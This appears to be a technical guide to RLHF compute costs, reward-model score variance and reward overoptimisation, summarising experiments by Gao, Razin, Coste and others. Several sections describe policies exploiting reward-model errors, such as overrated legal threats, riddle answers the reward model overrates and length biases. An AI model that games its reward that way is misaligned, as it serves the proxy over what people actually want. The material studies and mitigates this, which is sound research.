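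If the judge compares every pair of responses in a group instead of scoring each one, a group of eight needs 28 judgements instead of 8, so the judge generates 3.5 times as much text. Averaging several judgements of each response multiplies the amount of text again. Using the policy as its own judge, as DeepSeek does, avoids holding another model in memory, but the policy still has to generate the text of the judgements.

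Gholipour and colleagues warn that a judge's inference can delay the whole training step. The trainer can hide some of this delay by scoring each response as soon as it is finished, while others are still being generated. By contrast, the automatic checks in the first stage of *CantoneseLLM v2* took 0.003 hours over 150 steps. A reasoning judge therefore has to give noticeably better scores to justify the extra time and compute, and a developer should compare it with a conventional reward model at equal total compute, not at an equal number of steps.

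### Faster generation

A specialised inference engine is usually the first improvement to make. It adds a new response to the batch whenever one finishes, and it stores the responses' caches compactly. According to Hu and colleagues, one widely used engine, vLLM, wastes less than 4% of its cache memory. After each update, the trainer has to send the new weights to the engine, which means transferring 16 GB in the example. The vLLM project describes sending them directly between GPUs, or through shared GPU memory when the engine and trainer use the same GPUs.

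Hu and colleagues report that their system, which uses vLLM, trained on 1,024 prompts with PPO in 237 seconds, against 855 seconds for DeepSpeed-Chat, an older system. The gain over verl, a more recent competitor, was much smaller. Hu and colleagues give average speed-ups of 1.22, 1.42 and 1.68 times for models of 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, but their published step times give 1.15, 1.18 and 1.39. A developer who already uses a modern system can therefore expect a modest gain from switching.

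The time saved by faster generation depends on generation's share of each training step's time. Doubling generation speed shortens the step by 45% if generation takes 90% of it, but by only 16% if generation takes 31%.

Other systems reorganise the work. *ReaL* changes how it divides each model among the GPUs from one stage to the next. With a 70-billion-parameter policy, this raised throughput over a fixed arrangement by an average of 87% across three training methods. *TAILROLL* targets the slow responses. On mathematics problems with a cap of about 16,000 tokens, it cut generation time per step from 1,946 to 1,287 seconds and total step time by 22%, from 3,135 to 2,447 seconds.

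Shortening each step doesn't always make a run cheaper. If a change shortens each step by 20% but the policy needs 30% more steps to reach the same quality, the cost rises by 4%. Of the 80 methods Gholipour and colleagues compared, only 12 were reported both to speed up generation and to reduce the amount of generation needed for learning. They recommend comparing the cost of reaching a fixed level of quality.

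### Asynchronous training

Asynchronous systems keep some GPUs generating while others update the policy. This removes waiting but doesn't reduce the work. Suppose a step takes 60 seconds to generate and 40 seconds to train, and the average GPU is idle for 20 seconds of generation while the last responses finish. Running both stages at once can save at most those 20 seconds, because the average GPU is busy for the other 80.

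The drawback is that responses can be stale, because the trainer may update the policy one or more times after a response is generated and before using it. Gholipour and colleagues call the number of these updates the policy lag. The reward stays valid, but the gradient estimate needs PPO's probability ratios, whose error grows as the current policy moves away from the one that generated the response. The trainer should also calculate the KL penalty with the current policy's probabilities, but the penalty is still averaged over an older policy's responses.

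Xu (2026), in a guide to these systems, recommends setting a limit on the lag and adjusting how often the generating GPUs receive new weights. With a limit of two, for example, the trainer discards any response more than two updates old, or pauses until fresh ones arrive. Lowering the limit makes the updates more reliable but brings back some of the waiting.

Staleness also changes how to read the clip fraction. Clipped tokens on the first gradient step are no longer evidence of a software mismatch, because the policies already differ. A developer has to check for a mismatch separately, by comparing the probabilities that the generating and training programs compute with identical weights.

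For a first RLHF run with responses of about 1,000 tokens, synchronous training is easier to debug and probably wastes little time. Asynchronous training makes more sense when response lengths vary widely or a slow judge delays the rewards.

### Low-rank adapters

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains small matrices that modify them. A rank-16 adapter for a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix has two matrices of 4,096 × 16, which together have 0.8% as many parameters as the original. *Efficient RLHF* (2023) applied adapters to all the linear layers of the policy and critic, and did not test full training with PPO because of its "extreme cost".

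If the adapters have 1% as many parameters as the model, the example's policy needs 16 GB for frozen weights and 1.3 GB for training the adapter. The same weights can act as the reference policy when the adapter is switched off. Adding a 16 GB reward model brings the total to 33 GB instead of 160 GB. A PPO run whose critic has its own weights and adapter needs about 51 GB instead of 288 GB. Either run would fit on one 80 GB GPU if enough memory remains for activations and the generation cache.

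Adapters save much less time. The backward pass still carries gradients through the frozen layers, but it doesn't calculate gradients for their weights, so an update takes about 4 operations per parameter per token instead of 6. This removes 17% of the arithmetic from the critic-free step, but saves only about 46 GPU-hours, or 2%, in the 2,300-hour estimate because generation is no faster.

### Published compute figures

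Early RLHF papers reported costs that look high for the size of the models, or low compared with pretraining (the initial training on large amounts of text). *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports that training a 6.7-billion-parameter policy with PPO, using a reward model and critic of the same size, took about 320 GPU-days (7,680 GPU-hours). This is more than three times the estimate for the 8-billion-parameter example, but the GPUs and software of 2020 were much slower.

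The InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), measures compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations per second for a day. Training the 175-billion-parameter model with PPO, including some continued training on ordinary text, took 60 petaflop/s-days. Fine-tuning it on example answers took 4.9, and pretraining GPT-3 had taken 3,640. Reinforcement learning used about 12 times as much compute as the supervised stage, but only 1.6% as much as pretraining. The 60 petaflop/s-days come to 5.2 × 10^21 operations, about eight times as many as 1,000 PPO steps in the example.

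DeepSeek later reported spending $294,000 on training its reasoning model R1, according to CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1* estimates that pretraining the underlying model took 2.66 million GPU-hours, or about $5.3 million at $2 per GPU-hour. By these figures, training R1 from that model cost about 6% as much as the pretraining.

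*Context-Aware RL for Agentic and Multimodal LLMs* (2026), one of the year's smaller projects, reports about 240 to 288 GPU-hours for single runs on models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The balance between training stages varied greatly among such projects. In *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), supervised fine-tuning took about 17,205 GPU-hours, compared with 763 for the 40-step reinforcement-learning run behind the released model. Reinforcement learning took 1,697 GPU-hours in *CantoneseLLM v2*, while all its other training combined took 327.

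Published totals often leave out unsuccessful work. The 763 GPU-hours exclude tests, retries and discarded runs. *CantoneseLLM v2* reports that failed attempts added 775 GPU-hours, or 46%, to its total. The saving that Li, Li and colleagues got from a frozen critic also depended on 939 GPU-hours of earlier training, which produced both the critic and the starting policy. A budget for one successful run is therefore too small for most projects.

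At the upper end, *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) describes a study of more than 400,000 GPU-hours, including one run of 100,000 on an 8-billion-parameter model. It fitted a curve to the first half of that run and predicted the rest closely. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey with later additions, gives the curve as

r(C) = r₀ + (A − r₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B),

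where C is the compute spent, r₀ the starting performance, A the ceiling, B the steepness of the curve, and C_mid the compute that achieves half the possible gain. With r₀ = 30%, A = 70%, B = 1 and C_mid = 2,000 GPU-hours, performance reaches 50% after 2,000 GPU-hours, 60% after 6,000 and 66% after 18,000. The survey also reports that a larger mixture-of-experts model matched the 8-billion-parameter one with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute.

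That study measured success on problems with checkable answers. Fitting the same curve to a learned reward would predict how far the score will rise, but not when overoptimisation begins.

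## Checking whether the reward model separates the policy's responses

A run can also be slow because the reward model gives almost the same score to all of the policy's likely responses. The policy then has almost nothing to learn from, and neither faster generation nor a better baseline will help. A developer can check for this before training, with about as much compute as one training step.

### Reward variance and gradient variance

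Reward variance is the spread of the scores that a reward model gives to the policy's responses to a prompt:

Var(r) = E[ (r(x, y) − r̄(x))² ] = ½ E[ (r(x, y) − r(x, y′))² ],

where r̄(x) is the policy's average score on the prompt, and y and y′ are two independent responses. In the boiler example, with the policy split evenly between messages scoring 1.2 and 0.2, the reward variance is 0.25. A reward model that scored the same messages 0.71 and 0.69 would rank them the same way, but its reward variance would be 0.0001. The policy matters too. If it already sends the polite message 99% of the time, the variance under the first reward model is only 0.0099.

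Gradient variance is the noise in the estimated policy gradient. More rollouts reduce it but don't change reward variance, which limits the size of the true gradient. High gradient variance and low reward variance both hurt training.

### Why a flat reward gives a small gradient

Subtracting the average score leaves the gradient unchanged, so ∇J = E[ (r − r̄) S ], where S is the gradient of the response's log-probability. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then limits its length:

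‖∇J‖ ≤ √Var(r) · √E[ ‖S‖² ].

The second factor doesn't depend on the reward. With two messages and one logit at even odds, this factor is 0.5, so the gradient is at most half the standard deviation of the scores. Scores of 1.2 and 0.2 give a gradient of 0.25, and scores of 0.71 and 0.69 give 0.005.

A small gradient at the start would matter less if it could grow quickly. Razin, Wang and colleagues, in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, proved that it can't, because the higher derivatives of the objective are small too. The time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

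(average reward variance at the start)^(−1/3).

The same limit applies to the learned reward and to the quality people want. If reward variance falls a thousandfold, the minimum training time rises tenfold.

The real penalty may be larger than tenfold. For a simplified policy with a separate logit for every response, the team proved an exponent of −1/2, which makes the penalty about 32-fold. Their proof for language models uses a looser limit on the gradient than the inequality above. Replacing that limit with the inequality gives an exponent of −1/2 for language models too.

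The theorem assumes that scores lie in a fixed range, that the policy picks tokens with a softmax (as language models do), and that training follows the exact gradient in infinitely small steps. The minimum training time it gives also depends on how sensitive the network's outputs are to its parameters. This sensitivity could in principle grow during training and offset the low variance. The minimum time shrinks with the square of the response length, so for real responses it is far too small to predict how many steps training will take. Because it is only a minimum, high reward variance doesn't guarantee fast training.

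### Why accuracy is not enough

Most benchmarks measure a reward model's accuracy, the share of response pairs that it ranks correctly. Accuracy ignores the size of the gaps between scores, so a policy can improve arbitrarily slowly even when the reward model ranks every pair correctly. Razin and colleagues also proved that a policy can improve quickly with a reward model that gets almost every pair wrong, provided the reward model scores one good response far above all the others. The training time is then at most proportional to 1 divided by the policy's initial probability of writing that response.

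These results show what can happen, but not what usually happens. They use the simplified policy, and the fast case requires a small KL coefficient. At almost any level of accuracy, some reward models train a policy well and others do so badly. Accuracy still matters, because an inaccurate reward model is easier to overoptimise.

The best reward model also depends on the policy. Suppose one reward model gives a high score only to messages that describe the fault in detail, and another only to messages that cite the tenancy agreement. Both kinds of message might work equally well on the landlord. But if the policy almost never cites the agreement, the second reward model gives everything it writes the same low score, so the policy learns only from the first.

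### The Pythia experiment

Razin and colleagues tested the theory on Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, using prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. They used scores from ArmoRM, a strong public reward model, as the gold reward, a stand-in for true human preference. They relabelled the preference data with ArmoRM, used about 33,000 prompts to train reward models and kept about 8,300 for training the policy.

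The experiment used six reward models. Five were trained with the Bradley–Terry loss and differed only in the share of prompts whose comparison used two of the policy's own responses (on-policy pairs) instead of two responses from the dataset. The sixth was ArmoRM with its scores divided by a thousand on half of the prompts, so responses to those prompts kept their ranking but received nearly equal scores. The policy was then trained with RLOO, using two responses per prompt and β = 0.05, and each run was repeated three times.

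| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on dataset responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Flattened ArmoRM | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM (gold) | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The team first divided each model's scores by their standard deviation over 5,000 responses to 500 prompts, so the variances in the table are shares of the total. For ArmoRM, only about a quarter of the variance is between responses to the same prompt. The rest is between prompts, and RLOO's baseline removes it.

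The flattened model raised the gold reward much more slowly than the less accurate models. In the first couple of epochs, some of the trained reward models even outperformed ArmoRM itself. With longer training, their gold reward levelled off sooner and could fall. The accurate models also reached a given gold reward with less KL divergence, so a developer with a tight KL budget has more reason to prefer them.

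The next table gives the correlation between each property and the gain in reward after one epoch, which covered about half of the prompts:

| Property of the reward model | Gain in learned reward | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reward variance | 0.98 | 0.83 |
| Accuracy on the policy's responses | −0.76 | −0.28 |
| Accuracy on dataset responses | −0.93 | −0.51 |
| Average of variance and accuracy | 0.68 | 0.94 |

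These correlations come from only six reward models. The flattened one, with perfect accuracy and the lowest variance, accounts for much of the negative correlation with accuracy. Among the other five, reward variance and accuracy on the policy's responses rise together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. It does show that accuracy on responses the policy didn't write can be misleading, since a benchmark built from dataset responses would have ranked the 100% on-policy model last.

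Three variations with the smaller Pythia-1B gave weaker results:

| Policy and gold reward | Variance and learned reward | Variance and gold reward | Variance plus accuracy, and gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B, ArmoRM | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Pythia-1B, ArmoRM | 0.94 | 0.41 | 0.89 |
| Pythia-1B, fine-tuned on the reward models' data | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Pythia-1B, a different gold reward | 0.89 | 0.39 | 0.73 |

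Reward variance predicts how fast the learned reward rises, but it predicts real improvement poorly unless the developer also measures accuracy. In the third row, even the measure combining the two predicted poorly, partly because the five trained reward models had almost the same variance.

### High variance with low accuracy

Razin and colleagues also trained several policies with four public reward models. RewardBench is a widely used accuracy benchmark, and the last three columns give the gain in gold reward:

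| Reward model | RewardBench score | Pythia-1B | Llama-3.2-1B, fine-tuned by the team | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | 90.9 | 0.148 | 0.278 | **0.124** |
| GRM-Gemma-2-2B | 88.4 | **0.176** | 0.280 | 0.105 |
| RM-Tulu-V2-8B | 74.5 | 0.173 | **0.320** | 0.097 |
| RM-Gemma-2B | 65.4 | 0.108 | 0.274 | 0.101 |

Each policy had a different best reward model, and the one with the highest RewardBench score was best for only one of the three.

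RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance and produced the largest rise in learned reward on every policy. It was also the least accurate on the policies' own responses, at 64% to 68%. On Pythia-1B its learned reward rose by 0.474, but the gold reward rose by only 0.108, the smallest gain of the four. Its low accuracy mattered less on the two Llama policies, where it did about as well as most of the others.

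Reward variance also depends on the policy. RM-Tulu-V2-8B had a variance of 0.600 on the Llama version that the team fine-tuned, but 0.299 on the Instruct version.

### Why multiplying the scores doesn't help

Multiplying every score by ten multiplies the reward variance by a hundred, but it also scales up the noise in the gradient estimate and any errors in the scores, so the ratio of signal to noise stays the same. Adam largely cancels the change because it divides each update by the recent size of the gradient. The remaining effect is that the KL penalty becomes weaker relative to the reward.

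In preliminary tests, Razin and colleagues found that scaling up the rewards didn't change their results. They also divided each reward model's scores by that model's typical spread within a prompt, which gives all the models the same average reward variance. The original variances still had a correlation of 0.94 with the gain in learned reward.

GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which rescales each prompt separately and would almost exactly undo the flattening of ArmoRM. The theorem about training time therefore doesn't carry over to GRPO. In the tests with public reward models, switching from RLOO to GRPO narrowed the range of gold gains on the fine-tuned Llama policy from 0.274–0.320 to 0.274–0.290, which is within the variation between runs.

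But the division also magnifies scoring errors. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) gives the extreme case for a group of eight responses. If seven have equal scores and one scores slightly higher, that one gets an advantage of 2.47 and the others get −0.35, however small the difference. When the gaps between scores are about as large as the scoring errors, which responses get positive advantages is a matter of chance.

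Suppose the true quality of a policy's responses to a prompt and the reward model's errors are both normally distributed, with standard deviations of 0.5 and 0.2. The reward model then ranks 88% of pairs correctly. On a second prompt, where the responses are more alike and their quality has a standard deviation of 0.05, it ranks only 58% correctly. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each prompt's rewards, so both prompts get advantages of the same size, but the second prompt's are mostly noise. *RAGEN-2* (2026) similarly proves that, with this division, the minimum noise in a prompt's gradient estimate grows in proportion to 1 divided by its reward variance, if nothing else changes.

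*Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) is more favourable to dividing by the standard deviation of each prompt's rewards. It argues that giving more weight to prompts with consistent rewards makes training more stable, which is reasonable if the rewards are reliable. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that removing the division improved both the quality and the diversity of responses with a Bradley–Terry style reward, but made little difference with sparse, noise-free rewards.

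Dividing all the scores by one constant avoids the problem, but the policy then learns little from prompts with small gaps.

Scaling does not help if the scores are exactly equal. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) considers adding made-up responses with a reward of zero to a group in which every response is correct. The real responses then get positive advantages, which grow as more made-up responses are added, but larger advantages did not lead to better performance.

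### Reward variance can collapse later

A policy can start with plenty of reward variance and lose it during training. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) proved in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that a policy can get stuck for an arbitrarily long time on responses that are only decent.

Suppose the policy writes a vague but polite message 92% of the time (score 0.8), a rude one 7% of the time (score −1) and an excellent one 1% of the time (score 1). The average score is 0.68 and the reward variance is 0.21. In the simplest policy the team analysed, each message's logit rises in proportion to its probability times its advantage. The vague message's logit therefore rises 35 times as fast as the excellent one's, and the excellent message at first becomes rarer. By the time the policy writes the vague message 99.8% of the time and each of the others 0.1% of the time, the variance is only 0.003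 and learning has almost stopped.

If the reward model wrongly gave the vague message −1 as well, the initial variance would be lower, at 0.04, but the policy would move straight towards the excellent message. So some scoring errors help, and a reward model with higher initial variance doesn't always train the policy faster. The proof assumes exact gradients, a single prompt, and that learning one message doesn't make similar ones more likely. Without that last assumption, the policy may not get stuck when good and mediocre responses are alike.

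Shang and colleagues also tested whether accuracy predicts training results, using 13 reward models and four policies of 1 to 3 billion parameters. They compared ordinary accuracy with a version that does not count a ranking error if the rejected responses all score below the policy's average, since training is unlikely to make those responses more common. The second version usually predicted the gain in gold reward better, but no version's rank correlation with that gain reached 0.4, and some correlations were negative. Accuracy on the newer benchmark RewardBench 2 predicted training results much less well than accuracy on the training prompts.

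### A check before training

The procedure that Razin and colleagues used to measure their reward models also works as a check before a run:

1. Take 500 prompts from the training set and sample 10 responses to each from the starting policy, with the same settings as in training.
2. Score all 5,000 responses with the reward model.
3. Calculate the variance of the scores for each prompt, average it over the prompts, and divide by the variance of all 5,000 scores.
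4. Have people compare pairs of these responses, and count how often the reward model agrees with them.

With 1,000-token responses and the slow generation speed of 560 tokens per second, sampling takes about 2.5 GPU-hours, about 0.1% of the 2,300-hour run in the earlier example. The comparisons are likely to cost more than the sampling. With 400 pairs and an accuracy of 65%, the standard error is 2.4 percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish the best of the five trained reward models in the Pythia experiment from the worst, but not to distinguish the ones in between.

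There is no established threshold for the share in step 3. The trained and public reward models had shares between 0.25 and 0.76, and the deliberately flattened ones had shares between 0.09 and 0.16. The share is most useful for comparing several reward models on the same policy. The developer should also look at the raw Bradley–Terry scores for individual prompts, because an average can hide a large group of prompts with almost no spread. If a prompt's scores have a standard deviation of 1, two responses differ by about 1.1 on average, which corresponds to a predicted 76% preference for the higher-scoring one. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the predicted preference is 53%.

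| Spread | Accuracy on the policy's responses | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | Start with a short run |
| Low | High | Leave out the flattest prompts, or try another reward model |
| High | Low | Don't train, because the policy will learn the reward model's errors |
| Low | Low | Collect comparisons of the policy's own responses and retrain the reward model |

Razin and colleagues suggest, but did not test, two other remedies for low spread: training the reward model to leave larger gaps between chosen and rejected responses, and combining several reward models. Larger gaps help only if they reflect real differences in quality.

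Since no measure of accuracy predicts results well, a developer choosing between two or three reward models should do a short training run with each and have people compare the resulting policies. During the main run, the trainer already has the scores for each group of responses, so plotting their spread requires no extra scoring. If the spread falls, the policy may be answering consistently well, or it may be stuck on mediocre responses. To find out which, the developer can score some better responses from people or a stronger model. If the reward model scores these well above the policy's average, the policy is stuck.

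## Deciding when to stop optimising

If a reward model separates the policy's responses well, the learned reward can keep rising throughout the run, even after the policy is overoptimised. A developer therefore needs another measurement to detect overoptimisation, and a rule for when to stop.

### Why searching harder finds overrated responses

Suppose a response's learned score is its true quality plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed. A very high score then usually reflects both high quality and a lucky error. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the expected quality of a response with score s as

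mean quality + (s − mean score) · Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error)).

If the two variances are equal, half of any gain in score is real. The score increasingly overstates quality, but quality still rises.

For quality to fall, some errors must be much larger than this. Suppose quality and error both have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, except that one message to the landlord in a thousand is a pompous legal threat with a score of 10 and a true quality of −3. Best-of-N sampling draws N responses and keeps the one with the highest score:

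| N | Score of the best ordinary message | Its quality | Chance of picking a legal threat | Average quality overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1% | 1.05 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 10% | 1.32 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 63% | −1.05 |

Gao and colleagues give a real example, the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 answers was a sponge, with a learned score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a description of a tornado, with a learned score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was about potholes and had a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's, so the gold model makes mistakes too.

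In reinforcement learning, the policy that maximises reward minus β times the KL divergence from π_ref gives each response a probability proportional to π_ref(y | x) · e^(r/β). A response that the reward model overrates by 1 point therefore becomes e^(1/β) times too likely relative to a correctly scored one, which is 2.7 times at β = 1 and about 22,000 times at β = 0.1. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) shows that the loss from training on the learned reward instead of the true one grows exponentially with the size of the errors and with 1/β.

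### The experiment that measured the decline

Measuring the decline with human judges would have taken too many labels, so Gao and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter gold reward model. It scored 100,000 pairs of responses, and the higher-scoring response in each pair was labelled as preferred. They trained reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons, then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each one, using either best-of-N or PPO without a KL penalty. They set the starting policy's average score to 0 and the variance of the gold scores to 1.

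With d = √KL, these curves fitted the gold reward:

- best-of-N: d(a − b·d)
- reinforcement learning: d(a − b·ln d)

The term with a describes the initial gain, and the term with b describes the growing damage from responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. Both coefficients differ between the two methods.

If the initial policy's scores are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, training can raise the average score by at most σ√(2·KL), where KL is the trained policy's divergence from the initial policy. Doubling the maximum gain therefore takes four times the divergence.

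For best-of-N, the KL divergence is ln N − (N − 1)/N, which is 5.9 nats at N = 1,000 and 10.0 at N = 60,000. The team chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and the formula then predicted the results up to N = 60,000. The team did not test the reinforcement learning formula as strictly.

Reward model size had the clearest effect. In reinforcement learning, the same value of *a* fitted reward models of every size, while *b* fell as the reward model grew, so larger reward models gave a higher and later peak.

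More comparisons also helped, but the improvement didn't follow a simple formula. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons lowered the loss on held-out comparisons only from 0.686 to 0.684 (guessing gives 0.693), while training on 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655.

A 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold reward than the smaller one and so gained less, but its gold reward peaked at nearly the same KL divergence.

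### Reading the reinforcement-learning curve

The gold reward peaks where the derivative of d(a − b ln d) is zero:

a − b ln d − b = 0, so d = e^(a/b − 1), and the gold reward there is b·d.

With a = 1 and b = 0.5, the gold reward peaks at 1.36, where d = e ≈ 2.72 and the KL divergence is e² ≈ 7.4 nats.

| KL (nats) | Gold reward |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.31 |
| 7.4 | 1.36 |
| 16 | 1.23 |
| 25 | 0.98 |
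| 55 | 0 |
| 100 | −1.51 |

The peak is broad, so a developer doesn't need to find the exact maximum. Stopping anywhere between 4 and 12 nats loses less than 4% of the possible gain.

However, the position of the peak is very sensitive to the reward model. If b is 0.4 instead of 0.5, the best KL divergence is 20 nats, and if b is 0.6, it is 3.8. A KL budget taken from another project could therefore be several times too large or too small. A budget measured with best-of-N does not apply to reinforcement learning either, because Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence to reach the same point. The formula also fails close to the reference policy, where it gives an infinite slope.

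The gold model is a convenient stand-in for human labellers, but it can share errors with the reward models trained on its labels. The experiment also leaves out any gap between what labellers choose and what they want.

### What the KL penalty did, and what later work changed

Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty worked like early stopping: it made the run settle at a lower KL divergence without changing the gold reward at any given KL divergence. The penalty also raised the learned reward at a given KL divergence, which made the run look better without improving it. They warned that this result could depend heavily on their training settings.

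Later experiments suggested that the KL penalty is more useful when combined with other remedies. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated the design with 25% of the labels flipped to imitate human disagreement. With one reward model, preventing overoptimisation required a KL coefficient of 0.2, which clearly reduced performance. With several reward models and a cautious way of combining their scores, a coefficient of 0.01 was enough, with no notable loss in performance.

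Monteiro Paes and colleagues calculated the highest reward possible at each KL divergence and found that best-of-N came close to it, while PPO and GRPO fell well short. Some of a run's KL divergence therefore comes from changes that don't increase the reward, so two runs at 10 nats may have optimised the reward by different amounts.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) extended this work to methods that train on comparisons without a separate reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) showed that the safe KL budget grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

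### A bound on the reward model's error

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, relate a reward model's error on the policy's own responses to its error on the training data. For rewards between 0 and 1, averaged over the policy's own responses,

| average learned reward − average true reward | ≤ C · √L.

L is the reward model's mean squared error on the distribution of prompts and responses behind its training data. C is the coverage factor,

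C = √( E_train[ w² ] ),

where w is the probability of a prompt and response under the policy divided by their probability under the training distribution. If the two distributions are the same, C is 1. The proof rewrites the average error under the policy as E_train[w · error] and applies the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.

Suppose 1% of the responses in the training data are legal threats. The reward model overrates these by 0.5 and scores everything else perfectly, so √L is 0.05. If the policy starts writing legal threats half the time, w is 50 for the threats and about 0.5 for the rest, so C is 5.0. The bound and the actual error are both 0.25.

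If the reward model instead overrates every response by 0.05, C and √L are unchanged, so the bound is still 0.25, but the actual error is only 0.05. The bound is loose here because it assumes that the errors lie wherever the policy has moved most.

C also grows very quickly with the policy's KL divergence from the training distribution, because it is always at least e^(KL/2). At 7.4 nats, C is at least 40, so if rewards lie between 0 and 1, the bound is uninformative unless √L is below 0.025. C is infinite if the policy can produce something that the training distribution never could. Developers also can't measure L directly, because comparisons don't reveal true rewards.

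The bound is more useful for diagnosis. Tang and colleagues show that C is at most the product of one factor for changed prompts and another for changed responses. If tenancy questions make up 10% of the labelled prompts but 40% of the training prompts, and the mix within each group is the same, the prompt factor is 1.41. Labelling more tenancy questions reduces that factor, but stopping earlier doesn't.

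### Combining several reward models

An ensemble scores each response with several reward models, in the hope that they make different mistakes. Coste and colleagues compared three ways of combining the scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. Suppose five models score one message 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0 and 2.0, and another 5.0, 1.5, 1.0, 1.5 and 1.5:

| Message | Mean | Lowest | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
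|---|---|---|---|
| Models agree | 2.00 | 1.90 | 2.00 |
| One very high score | 2.10 | 1.00 | 1.03 |

The mean prefers the second message because of a single outlier. The other two are pessimistic scores, which count disagreement against a response.

Coste and colleagues used ensembles of five reward models that differed only in their random seeds. In best-of-N sampling with 44-million-parameter reward models, the ensembles raised the final gold reward by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. Combining the five scores pessimistically prevented overoptimisation up to N = 12,500, but averaging them did not when the labels were noisy. With PPO, the pessimistic scores had to be combined with a small KL penalty to prevent overoptimisation completely.

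In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues used human preference data and reached a less favourable conclusion. Their reward models had similar accuracy on ordinary test data, but two models with different pretraining seeds disagreed on the best of 16 responses more than half the time. Ensembles whose members had different pretraining seeds worked better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning, and both beat single models. But all members shared some errors. Policies trained for factual summaries made them too short, policies trained for summary quality made them too long, and assistants overused formulaic answers. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that adding models averages out independent errors but not shared ones.

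Ensembles also need comparable scores, because the lowest Bradley–Terry score means little when each model adds its own constant. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a small penalty during reward-model training that pushes the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero. *Towards Reliable Alignment* (Banerjee and Gopalan, 2024) reports that ten identically trained reward models gave one answer about Superman widely different scores, though some of that spread may just reflect different constants.

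Banerjee and Gopalan multiply the KL penalty on each response by the variance of its scores across the reward models. The policy can then move freely towards responses on which the models agree. In a simulation, this cut the standard deviation of the policy's true reward from 0.13 to 0.04 without lowering the average.

### Pessimism with one reward model

*Mitigating Reward Overoptimization via Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, by Zhang, Ton and colleagues, estimates uncertainty from a single reward model. The uncertainty is proportional to √(eᵀM⁻¹e), where e is the model's last-layer vector for a response and M is a matrix summarising the vectors from the training comparisons. It is large when a response is unlike the training data. In two tests with a gold reward model, it rose as the learned and gold rewards diverged.

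The training method AdvPO searches for the plausible reward model least favourable to the policy as a whole, instead of penalising each response separately. It also measures the policy against a set of reference responses. In judgements that combined GPT-4 with human labelling, AdvPO beat PPO by 31% to 20% on dialogue and by 75% to 18% on summarisation, and the rest were ties. When PPO also used good reference responses, AdvPO's lead on summarisation shrank to 55% against 39%, so those responses explain part of the lead.

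Distributionally robust methods account for every reward function within a set distance of the learned one. The ordinary version maximises the lowest reward the policy could get under any of these functions, which can be too cautious. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) instead proposes minimising the largest possible regret, which is the gap in reward between the policy and the best policy for the same reward function.

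In the boiler example, the polite message scores 1.2 and the curt one 0.2. Suppose the errors in the two scores could total as much as 2. Maximising the lowest possible reward then splits the policy evenly between the messages, which ignores the ranking. Minimising the largest regret sends the polite message 75% of the time. In practice, the method adds a bonus to GRPO's rewards, mainly for high-scoring responses that the policy rarely writes, and allows for larger errors as the KL divergence grows.

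Wang and colleagues trained a 0.5-billion-parameter policy with five seeds per method. The table gives the peak gold reward of each:

| Method | Peak gold reward | Learned reward at that point | KL at that point (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust to regret | 1.43 | 2.53 | 32 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 | 39 |
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 | 27 |
| Ensemble, mean minus variance | 1.00 | 2.66 | 36 |
| Ensemble, mean | 0.94 | 2.55 | 33 |
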